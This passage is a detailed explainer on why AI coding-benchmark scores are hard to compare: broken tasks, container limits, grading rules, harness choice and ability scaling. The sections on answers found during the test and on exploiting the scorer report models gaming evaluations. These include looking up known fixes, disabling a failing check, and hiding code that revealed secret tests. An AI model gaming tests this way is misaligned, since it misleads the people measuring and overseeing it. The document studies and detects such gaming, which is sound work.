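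OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. By then, the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and that engineers found 249 in a separate review. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

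The agents judged that 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks have tests so lenient that incomplete fixes pass, which can raise scores. The other faulty tasks, about 23% of the benchmark, have overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions. A model that failed all of this second group could score at most about 77%. The record is 80.3%, so at least one model passed some tasks that reviewers thought unfair, whether by guessing well, remembering the fix or finding it during the test.

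No single benchmark has become the standard. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that models copied fixes from project histories. It switched to DeepSWE, which has 113 problems in five programming languages. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes these problems as drawn from private code. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode, which assesses whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code change. FrontierCode's current edition has 132 unpublished tasks. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", though CAISI still included it in its July assessment of GLM-5.2.

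### Memory limits on the test machine

A coding agent works inside a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a computer's memory and processing power. Anthropic noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors. Its containers stopped as soon as they exceeded the recommended memory for a task, even briefly, while the leaderboard's containers allowed short overruns.

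In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model, harness and benchmark tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended limits to no limits. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strictest setting to 0.5% with no limits, and the benchmark score rose by 6 points, more than chance would easily explain.

Raising the resource limits to three times the recommended level cut errors to 2.1%, but the score barely changed because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4 points. The agent could now use methods that had been impossible under the lower limits, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

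In one task, the agent must fit a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing standard data-science tools, which under strict limits uses up the memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory. Memory limits can therefore favour one company's model over another's, although Anthropic tested the effect rigorously only on its own models.

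The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. It advises readers to doubt leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. CAIS, for example, publishes its setup for SWE-bench Pro, which allowed each task 8 processors, 16 gigabytes of memory and 100 minutes.

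Pass rates may depend on the time of day. Anthropic saw them fluctuate, probably because its API responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it didn't measure the effect. A company can reserve machines for its own tests, which outside evaluators can seldom do.

### How answers are marked

**Answer matching** suits questions with a short correct answer. A program searches the model's reply for a letter or number and compares it with the key, but it may miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. Some programs don't read a written reply and instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested one small open-weight model with three popular testing packages on nominally the same settings. The model's scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and by up to 22.7 on BBQ, a test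 of social bias. One package compared the probabilities of the full answers, and another compared only those of the answer letters. Each test had about 300 questions, so chance can't explain gaps this large. Such gaps are less of a concern for today's leading models, because evaluators usually score their written answers.

**Hidden tests** are programs that check a model's code after the model has finished. SWE-bench Verified normally requires a fix to pass every test, so one that passes nine out of ten counts as a failure. A model that passes all ten tests on half its tasks and nine out of ten on the rest has solved 50% of the tasks but passed 95% of the tests.

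CAISI has described its scoring rule in two ways. In May 2026, it defined its results as the percentage of tasks solved, and gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 74% on SWE-bench Verified. In July, it described the score as the percentage of test cases passed, and gave the same model 73.6%. CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', and suggests that prompts, harnesses and token budgets are the likely causes. Partial credit for passing some of a task's test cases can't be the reason, since it would raise scores.

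**Model graders** mark answers that a simple program can't, such as an explanation of how some code works. Artificial Analysis uses one for SWE-Atlas-QnA, a set of 124 questions about software projects with 1,306 marking criteria, or about 10.5 per question. Until July 2026 an answer could earn partial credit, but now it earns credit only if it meets every criterion. A model that meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all of them on about 58% of the questions.

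This rule also magnifies the grader's mistakes. A grader that wrongly rejects 1% of the criteria an answer meets would fail about one perfect answer in ten. Artificial Analysis now takes five votes on each criterion, which reduces random mistakes but not those the grader makes every time. It has also reworded 127 criteria to get more consistent verdicts and changed the grader from Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Luna. Both graders come from companies with models on the leaderboard. Artificial Analysis publishes the questions and the grader's settings, so anyone who suspects favouritism can repeat the grading with another model.

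**Simulated users** affect how hard a task is. In tau-bench, the task is easier if the simulated customer gives the order number at once than if the agent has to ask three times. Epoch AI warns that the choice of model to act as grader or user can have a sizable effect on scores. Two tau-bench results are comparable only if the same model version played the customer.

### Answers found during the test

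A model that never saw a benchmark in training may still find the answers while it works. SWE-bench tasks come from real bugs that programmers have already fixed, and the fixes are often online or in the project's saved history. In November 2025, CAISI reported that it had searched its test records and found few such cases. Across 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, OpenAI's o3 had solved two by reading a newer version of the code, and the other four models had solved none that way.

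Newer models look up known fixes much more often than older ones. Cursor, which sells a coding product and its own model, Composer, had an AI agent review 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Opus had looked up the known fix in 63% of its successful attempts. Cursor then removed the project histories and blocked nearly all internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

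Fixes that Opus 4.8 looked up accounted for about 55 points of its original score, but blocking internet access lowered the score by only 14 points. The model could apparently have fixed about three quarters of those bugs by itself. Some of the drop may have come from blocking legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation.

On SWE-bench Multilingual, the restrictions changed the order of the models. Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points with open access and trailed it by 4.5 under the restrictions. With only 300 tasks, either gap could be chance, so the evidence for a reversal is weak. But the losses clearly varied between models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost between 1 and 4 points, while Opus 4.8 lost 9 at its highest effort. Cursor competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, though its findings were at least as damaging to its own model, Composer 2.5. The size of the effect also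 depends on the prompt, since models tried to find the answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

Many evaluators now close these routes. Epoch AI blocks internet access on SWE-bench Verified and deletes all project history after the original bug report. CAIS hides the history and blocks the code-sharing site GitHub, but warns that stronger models may find other ways. SWE-bench's developers have also removed later history from their official files. Scores from before these changes may therefore be higher than newer ones, even on tasks with the same names.

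### Refusals as lost points

Some benchmarks include security work, such as finding weaknesses in software, which a model or its safeguards may refuse to do. Suppose a model refuses 5 of 100 tasks and solves 80 of the rest. It scores 80% if refusals count as failures and 84% if the evaluator leaves them out. If a weaker fallback model takes over and solves 3 of the 5, the score is 83%. Published scores for Anthropic's Fable models have used all three methods.

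Artificial Analysis gives full credit for tasks that a fallback model completes. If a provider's filter blocks an attempt, Artificial Analysis retries up to ten times before recording a zero. If the model itself refuses, it records a zero immediately. A company whose filter blocks requests inconsistently therefore gets more chances than one whose model refuses. Artificial Analysis also publishes how often refusals end an attempt. A rate of 2% means that refusals lower the model's score by at most 2 points, and probably less, since it might have failed some of those tasks anyway. Government evaluators can sometimes avoid these blocks and refusals by testing versions with some safeguards switched off.

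### Credit for exploiting the scorer

Models can also earn points without doing the task by exploiting how it is scored, which researchers call reward hacking. In CAISI's 2025 records, o4-mini passed five SWE-bench Verified tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but didn't properly fix the bug. In one, the bug was a built-in check that failed when it shouldn't, and o4-mini disabled it.

Reward hacking has a particularly large effect on METR's time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR measures task length by how long humans take, then fits a curve to a model's results to find the length at which it predicts the model will succeed half the time. GPT-5.4's results first suggested a horizon of about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours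 once METR disallowed them. That correction would have moved GPT-5.4 from above to below a rival model that had a 10-hour horizon without reward hacking.

The choice mattered even more for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found that this model cheated more than any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. METR's usual method counts such attempts as failures and gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because METR then has no results for several of the long tasks that matter most.

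Counting an exploit as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the work without cheating. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and it regards all estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. It also suspects that how often models cheat depends partly on the wording of prompts and instructions.

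Evaluators now routinely look for reward hacking before they publish. METR runs each task six times, flags suspicious attempts with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and has several people review the flagged attempts. Artificial Analysis has an AI agent read every passing attempt on Terminal-Bench 4.1, including each command and its result, and changes the score to zero if the model tampered with the tests or copied the answer. A model that searches for the answer, finds nothing and then solves the task itself keeps its credit. For tasks that require running the model's code, Terminal-Bench's developers have also made cheating harder by running that code separately from the grading program.

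Checks for cheating can miss cases. CAISI had people confirm each successful case its software found, but warns that others may have gone unnoticed. Artificial Analysis uses different checks for FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench, and advises against comparing cheating rates between the two.

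## One shared harness, each lab's own product, or several harnesses

After settling the tasks, test machines and scoring, an evaluator still has to choose a harness for each model. In a shared-harness comparison, every model runs in the same harness under the same budget. In a best-setup comparison, each model runs with the harness and settings that suit it best, and the harness is often its maker's own product. In a crossed design, every model runs in each of several harnesses.

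| Design | The same for every model | Claim it can support | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared harness | Tasks, scoring, budget and harness | Model A beats model B in this harness | The harness may suit A better than B |
| Best setup | Tasks and scoring | System A beats system B, or a model can do at least this much | One system may have had more tuning or more money |
| Several harnesses | Tasks, scoring and the list of harnesses | A tends to beat B in harnesses like these | The harnesses may be too few or badly chosen |

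The choice of design can determine which company ranks first. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 in *Finding the Right Fit*. They ran both models at high reasoning effort in four third-party harnesses, and also ran each model in its maker's own product. The two models can therefore be compared under all three designs on the same tasks.

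| Comparison | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in OpenHands | 57% | 49% | Opus, 8 |
| Both in openJiuwen | 41% | 54% | Astra, 13 |
| Both in DeepSeek Harness | 35% | 52% | Astra, 17 |
| Both in PI | 30% | 60% | Astra, 30 |
| Claude Code against Codex | 49% | 56% | Astra, 6 |
| Each in its highest-scoring harness | 57% | 60% | Astra, 3 |
| Average of the four shared harnesses | 41% | 54% | Astra, 13 |

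With 63 tasks and one scored run of each, the gap between two independent scores has a standard error of about 9 points. Opus's lead in OpenHands could therefore be chance, and so could Astra's leads when each model had its own product or its best harness. Astra's lead in PI is too large to be chance. The gap between the two models also shifted by 38 points from OpenHands to PI, which chance would rarely produce. An evaluator who used only one of these harnesses would have reported close scores with OpenHands or a large lead for Astra with PI.

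Different designs sometimes produce the same ranking. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on 36 long AI research tasks. The three models finished in the same order when all ran in Claude Code, when each ran in its maker's product, and when all ran in OpenCode.

### Matching the design to the claim

In its May 2026 guide for outside evaluators, OpenAI separates two kinds of capability claim that release tables tend to mix. The first, "capability under strong elicitation", is that a system can do a certain kind of task when the setup draws out its best credible performance. To test this, the evaluator should use whatever harness, tools and budget a capable user would reasonably use, and report the tokens, cost and time. The second, a "controlled comparison", is that one system outperforms another under a shared setup. For this, the evaluator keeps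 the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and uses either one harness or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance.

OpenAI's controlled comparison includes both shared-harness and crossed designs. If each system runs in a setup optimised for it, OpenAI asks evaluators to label the result a system-to-system or strong-elicitation comparison.

The labels matter because each kind of evidence only weakly supports the other claim. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated cyberattacks when the harness condensed long sessions and kept the relevant details. You could still rank models with a shared harness that lacked this feature, but a failure in it wouldn't show that GPT-5.5 lacked the ability. Even if a larger test confirmed Astra's 6-point lead in the Codex row above, the lead would be for Codex with Astra over Claude Code with Opus, so it wouldn't show which model a company that builds its own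 harness should buy.

Choosing the harnesses in advance also limits the evaluator's freedom to pick which results to report. Someone who had run all of Li and colleagues' tests could publish only the OpenHands row or only the PI row, and either would look like a fair, controlled test.

### Who uses which design

Shared harnesses for model comparisons are usually simple. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a command line as its only tool and never condenses the session record, so an attempt ends if the record outgrows the context window. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) found that 39 of 166 runs on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard used mini-SWE-agent, and Epoch AI recommends it for comparing models. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with the ReAct agent built into Inspect, the open-source evaluation software from the UK's AISI. A ReAct agent lets the model take an action, shows it the result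 and repeats.

In release tables, companies generally favour the best setup for their own models. When measuring time horizons, METR combines features of a shared and a best setup. It uses the same tasks and scoring for every model but may choose a different harness for each, such as ReAct, its own Triframe, Claude Code or Codex. Triframe prompts several copies of the model to propose actions, has other copies rate them, and carries out only the top-rated one.

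METR makes this choice on a small development set and then runs the chosen setup on a separate test set. The highest of five scores on the same tasks is usually partly luck, as it may be in the "highest-scoring harness" row above. Using separate tasks for the final test keeps that luck out of the published result.

Princeton's HAL and the Harbor-Index, a collection of 82 difficult tasks from 29 benchmarks, list the harness and model together. Readers can see which pair produced a score, but they can separate the model's effect from the harness's only if the same models appear in more than one harness. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, 93 of the 111 models that Bulut identified appear in only one harness. HAL's results for USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, cover 13 models and two harnesses but only 14 combinations, so just one model ran in both. Comparing two rows from such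 a list may be no more informative than comparing two release tables.

### Why METR tested its models again

A shared setup makes scores comparable only while it stays the same. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) announced that METR had expanded its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect. Either change could affect a model's measured time horizon, so a new model tested on the new setup might look better or worse than an old model tested on the old one for reasons unrelated to the models.

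METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models that had older figures. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the harness, and some had been too far behind the leaders at release to affect the trend.

Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon rose from 289 minutes on the old setup to 320 on the new one, and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214. Opus's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old setup and 1.5 times on the new. Comparing Opus's new figure with GPT-5's old one would have given a ratio of 2.3. All four estimates have wide intervals, but mixing the setups would have added an avoidable error to that uncertainty.

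METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems to find out how much the software alone mattered. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, and METR thinks the harness and prompts used there probably suited them slightly better. o3's horizon was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. METR attributes most of the change in its published estimates to the new tasks and to chance.

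### A grid in which the harness mattered more

Crossed designs, which run every model in every harness, can measure whether scores depend more on the model or the harness. In May 2026, Zhang, Xu and colleagues argued that for long tasks and models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model. They tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with two runs for each combination.

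The minimal harness keeps the whole history, doesn't retry failed tools and never checks the work. The improved one summarises old steps, shortens the tool descriptions and retries after certain errors. The full one also has the model check its work at every step, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier state. The table gives average pass rates in percent, with their variances at the edges.

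| Harness | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.1 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 55.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 58.5 | 59.0 | 56.5 | 1.17 |
| Full | 63.5 | 60.5 | 65.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across harnesses | 12.17 | 13.72 | 29.56 | |

A variance is the average squared distance from the mean. GLM-5.1's scores have a mean of 58.2 and lie 5.7 points below, 1.7 below and 7.3 above it, so their variance is 29.56. The three variances across harnesses average 18.48, and the three across models average 2.37. Dividing the first average by the second gives the paper's main result, a ratio of 7.8.

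The ranking of two models in the grid also reversed between harnesses in six of nine possible cases, counting each of the three pairs of models across each of the three pairs of harnesses. For example, GPT-5.4 beat GLM-5.1 by 2.5 points in the minimal harness but lost to it by 2 points in the full one.

The harness effect is convincing because every model improved from the minimal harness to the improved one, and again to the full one, in both runs. The ratio of 7.8 is harder to apply elsewhere because it depends on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. They picked three models that scored within 0.8 points of one another on a public coding leaderboard, and they designed the harnesses to be different.

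If Zhang, Xu and colleagues had added a fourth model that scored 20 points below the average of the others in every harness, the average variance across models would have risen from 2.4 to about 77. If that model had been about as sensitive to the harness as the rest, the ratio would have dropped from 7.8 to 0.24. Removing the minimal harness from the real grid, without adding a model, lowers the ratio to 3.3. The researchers limit their claim to models of comparable ability and don't present 7.8 as universal, but choosing comparable models makes a high ratio much more likely.

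The six reversals are weaker evidence than they seem. The best and worst models in each harness were 2.5 to 5 points apart. If two models disagree on 20 of 100 tasks, the gap between them has a standard error of about 4.5 points in one run. A second run reduces the noise between runs, but not the noise from which 100 tasks the researchers drew. Three of the reversals also depend on a half-point lead between models that tied in the first run and differed by one task in the second.

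Bulut's analysis of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard gave nearly the opposite result. It used 35 runs of ten models and ten harnesses, with enough overlap to separate the effects of model and harness. The model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, the harness for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. In the grid above, the same kind of analysis attributes about 3% of the variance to the model, 88% to the harness and the rest to the pairing. Only 2 of 15 comparisons on the leaderboard reversed.

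Bulut's shares are imprecise, with a 95% interval for the model's share from 54% to 93%. The two studies don't contradict each other, because the leaderboard has collected models of very different ability over almost three years, while the grid's three models were chosen for their similar ability. A buyer choosing between last year's model and this year's is closer to Bulut's case, while one choosing between two current leaders may be closer to the grid. Other recent studies found small harness effects on average. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, report that changing the harness altered about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 2.7% of the variance in its results to the model and 0.3% to the harness.

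### How reliably a leaderboard ranks models

Evaluators can ask how far a ranking would hold up in other harnesses and on other tasks, rather than whether models or harnesses matter more. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (October 2026) estimated this with generalizability theory, a method from educational testing. A school might use it to find out whether students' marks depend on their ability, the essay questions or the teacher who marked them. On a leaderboard, the models correspond to the students, the tasks to the questions and the harnesses to the teachers.

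The method splits the variation in results into parts and then counts some parts as signal and others as noise. For a ranking of models, with V for variance, T for the number of tasks and H for the number of harnesses, the reliability is

V(model) / [ V(model) + V(model–task)/T + V(model–harness)/H + V(residual)/(T × H) ]

V(model) measures the lasting differences between models. V(model–task) is large if some models are especially good at particular tasks, and V(model–harness) is large if some models do especially well in particular harnesses. The residual contains everything else, including chance. A reliability of 1 means the scores reflect only lasting differences between models, and 0 means they reflect none. The formula leaves out a harness's average effect because a harness that helps every model equally doesn't change their order.

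Take invented variances of 1 for the model, 1 for model–harness, 1 for model–task and 3.29 for the residual. The last value is the one that the researchers' statistical scale fixes. A test with 50 tasks in one harness has a reliability of

1 / (1 + 1/50 + 1/1 + 3.29/50) = 0.48

With the same 50 tasks in four harnesses, it is

1 / (1 + 1/50 + 1/4 + 3.29/200) = 0.78

Adding tasks would barely improve the reliability of the single-harness test. Its largest source of noise is the model–harness term, which doesn't depend on the number of tasks, T, so even with unlimited tasks the reliability would only reach 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.50.

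The same data rank complete systems much more reliably. A customer who will use Codex with GPT-6 Astra wants to know how that pairing performs, so the harness effect and the model–harness effect now count as signal. If the harness and harness–task variances are also 1, the system ranking has a reliability of 0.97 with 50 tasks.

Hardy and colleagues found this pattern in HAL's nine benchmarks. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed systems but from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models. Adding unlimited similar tasks would have raised the model figures by at most about 0.10. The lowest model figure, 0.148, is for Online-Mind2Web, where agents carry out errands on real websites. That benchmark already has 300 tasks, and an infinite number would raise the figure only to 0.153.

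The researchers also estimated how similarly two harnesses would rank the same models on the same tasks. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the estimates ranged from 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard. They are rough because HAL used only two or three harnesses per benchmark. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web, for example, runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

HAL also tends to pair a general harness with one built for the benchmark, and results from two similar coding products might agree more often. Closely matched models, as in the grid of GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, reduce V(model) and thus the reliability, however good the benchmark is. The figures therefore apply to these leaderboards and these models, and a reliable ranking could still measure the wrong ability.

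### Can a harness be neutral?

Critics of shared harnesses object that models do badly outside the software they trained in. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a model inside existing products raised its score by 22.6 points in Codex but only 0.6 in Qwen Code, the harness made by the model's own developer. The model was presumably already familiar with Qwen Code, so unfamiliarity may explain much of its initial disadvantage in Codex.

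Even small harness rules can favour one model. PI sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 of its runs in the experiment by Li and colleagues got stuck on a final command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra usually set its own limits, and its highest scores on two of three benchmarks came with PI. OpenHands stops a run when the model repeats the same failing action. It stopped 55 runs for this reason, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 had repeatedly sent an edit request without the required content. Other harnesses let Kimi continue. On one task, OpenHands stopped Kimi after it had finished its design but before it had written any code. The same design passed in PI and openJiuwen.

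*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the objection to time horizons, arguing that METR misses much of the recent progress because it doesn't test models in Claude Code or Codex. METR had tested several models in them, most recently in February 2026, and found no clear benefit. When METR resampled its results many times, Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%.

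METR suggests that Claude Code and Codex don't excel on its tasks because people mostly use them interactively. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, even though no user was present. METR also warns that its connections to the two products were somewhat rough. It checked whether Claude Code had run short of tokens, but quadrupling the token budget barely changed the preliminary result.

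Other direct tests have had similar results. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran 80 private programming tasks twice in each setup. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's own agent software and 50.0% in deepagents, a harness that works with many companies' models. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's software and 54.4% in deepagents. The 95% intervals include leads of up to about 7 points for the companies' own software, so these results rule out a large average advantage but not a useful one. The average may also combine opposite effects. Opus did 9 points worse in Anthropic's software on tasks from real projects and 24 points better on contest problems, though Arjmandi split the tasks this way only after seeing the results.

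Li and colleagues found that Claude Code was the best harness for Opus 5 on two of three benchmarks, while Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra. Leading models therefore seem to lose little performance on average in a good neutral harness, but they can lose a lot in a badly matched one.

*The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defends shared harnesses by comparing models to graphics chips. A chip can't run a benchmark without a computer around it, so testers put every chip in the same computer. The paper rejects using Claude Code or Codex as the shared harness, because a rival's model would then be tested partly on how well it works with software designed for a different model.

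OpenAI, by contrast, suggests its open-source Codex CLI as a possible shared harness. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) offers some support for Zhu and colleagues. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 39 of 58 chains of coding tasks in mini-SWE-agent but only 31 in Codex CLI. Codex CLI didn't improve the result of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 either, so mini-SWE-agent, the simpler harness, was at least as good for both companies' models.

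Evaluators can also test which harness is least unfair. In their October study, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory compared each model's results in each harness with that model's best results in any harness. OpenCode came closest to the best results overall, and was about equally close for all three models analyzed. This makes it a sensible shared harness for those three, but a different harness could be fairer if the comparison included a new model that behaves differently.

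Comparisons that use each model's best setup reward a company for its software engineers and budget as well as its model. A company also knows how to tune its own product and has little reason to tune a rival's. OpenAI now gives outside evaluators advice on getting the best performance from its models, which helps if all companies do the same.

A common spending limit would remove part of the advantage, though spending more doesn't always help. In the Terminal-Bench tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it scored 8 points lower. Good engineering also benefits customers, and it distorts a comparison only when a reader attributes its effects to the model's weights.

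Supporters of best-setup tests argue that separating a model from its harness is artificial because nobody uses a model without one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept this for products but reply that a table presented as a ranking of models has to isolate the model's contribution. Which score is useful also depends on the user. A programmer who subscribes to Claude Code needs the score for Claude Code. For a company that calls Claude through the API from its own software, results from several other harnesses are a better guide to what it can expect.

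Running the same tasks in four harnesses takes four times as many runs, but the evaluator can use fewer tasks. In the invented example above, 50 tasks in one harness gave a reliability of 0.48, while 12 tasks in each of four harnesses give 0.71 with only 48 runs. With so few tasks, each score would be very uncertain, but the ranking of the models would be more likely to hold elsewhere.

Hardy and colleagues project similar savings from spreading tasks more evenly across benchmarks. They estimate that this would be about as reliable as HAL's full set of tests but cost $19,000 instead of more than $47,000. Zhang, Xu and colleagues list $216 in model fees for their small grid, and they consider two models in two harnesses the minimum for a valid crossed design.

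Besides paying fees, evaluators have to connect every harness to the benchmark and check that it works. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a basic connection and 73.4% with a complete one. A careless evaluator could easily blame the low score on the harness or the model. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model even in a single harness. Popular harnesses also get more than two updates a day, so evaluators have to record the exact version of each harness and model in a grid, and part of the grid may be out of date by the time the last run finishes.

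## Putting models tested on different benchmarks on one scale

Shared-harness, best-setup and crossed comparisons all require the models to attempt the same tasks, but published scores seldom cover the same tasks. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's releases, and 38.5% in only one release. Very few were widely used, including GPQA-Diamond and the coding test LiveCodeBench. Developers also described the same benchmark as testing different abilities.

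### Why averages mislead

One shortcut is to average whatever scores a model has. These three invented models have each taken two of three tests.

| Model | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis | 73% | 27% | not tested | 50% |
| Plover | 88% | not tested | 12% | 50% |
| Wren | not tested | 73% | 27% | 50% |

The models all average 50%, but they are far from equal. Plover beats Ibis on the easy test, Wren beats Plover on the hard test, and Wren beats Ibis by 46 points on the medium test. Wren's average only matches the others' because Wren has no score on the easy test. Any developer could raise a model's average by publishing more scores from easy tests.

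### Abilities and difficulties

Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together. In its simplest form, the one-parameter or Rasch model, each AI model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is the logistic function of the difference:

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

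A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher. It falls to 27% if its ability is one unit lower and 12% if it is two units lower. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e, or about 2.7.

We can place the table's scores on this scale in a few steps if we assume that all tasks within a test are equally hard.

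1. Ibis scored 73% on the easy test and 27% on the medium test. Its ability is therefore one unit above the first test's difficulty and one unit below the second's, so the medium test is two units harder.
2. By the same reasoning, Wren's scores make the hard test two units harder than the medium one.
3. Plover's scores put the hard test four units above the easy one, which agrees with the other two links.
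4. If Ibis has an ability of 0, the tests have difficulties of −1, 1 and 3. Plover's ability is then 1 and Wren's is 2.

The formula also predicts the missing scores. Ibis would get about 5% on the hard test, Plover 50% on the medium test and Wren 95% on the easy test. With all nine scores, the averages would be 35%, 50% and 65%.

Two benchmarks can be linked by models that were tested on both, or by a chain of such overlaps through other benchmarks. If two groups of benchmarks had no such link, an analyst could add ten units to every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty in one group without changing any predictions, so the data couldn't show which group's models were better.

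Real results never agree this neatly, so a program adjusts all the abilities and difficulties until the predictions fit the results as closely as possible. Only the differences between the abilities and difficulties matter, and the publisher chooses the zero point and the unit.

When every AI model takes every task, the one-parameter model ranks them in the same order as their pass rates. *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of defensive security work, gave each agent the same 250 tasks four times, and the fitted abilities followed the order of the pass rates. The fit was still useful because it placed tasks and agents on one scale. On that scale, the strongest agent had less than a 50% chance of passing each of an estimated 66 tasks (95% interval: 48 to 78).

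### From points to odds

The US evaluators at CAISI apply the one-parameter model to individual tasks and then change the unit, so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten. In May 2026, CAISI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800. The gap is 460 points, which multiplies the odds by

10^(460/400) = 14.1

If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds on that task are then 14.1 to 1, a success rate of 14.1/15.1, or about 93%. GPT-5.5 would succeed 61% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves 10% of the time, and 99% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves 90% of the time. Each score has a 95% margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the gap between the scores has a margin of about 40 points, and GPT-5.5's odds are between 11 and 18 times those of DeepSeek's model.

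The factor of 14 applies to the odds of solving a single task, not to a benchmark total. For example, if DeepSeek's model had a 1% chance of solving each task in one third of a benchmark, 50% in another third and 99% in the rest, its expected total would be 50%. GPT-5.5 would have chances of about 12%, 93% and nearly 100%, for an expected total of 69%. Its odds on the total would be only about 2.2 times as high, because both models solve nearly all of the easiest tasks and usually fail the hardest.

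CAISI's totals for the two models are closer than 460 points might suggest. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs between programming languages, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44%. On FrontierScience they scored 79% and 74%. The mix of easy and hard tasks may partly explain why these gaps differ. But the gap also seems wider in some fields than in others, and a single score averages over the fields. CAISI weighted its five fields equally, and the benchmarks within each field equally, so a benchmark with many tasks doesn't dominate.

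### The Epoch Capabilities Index

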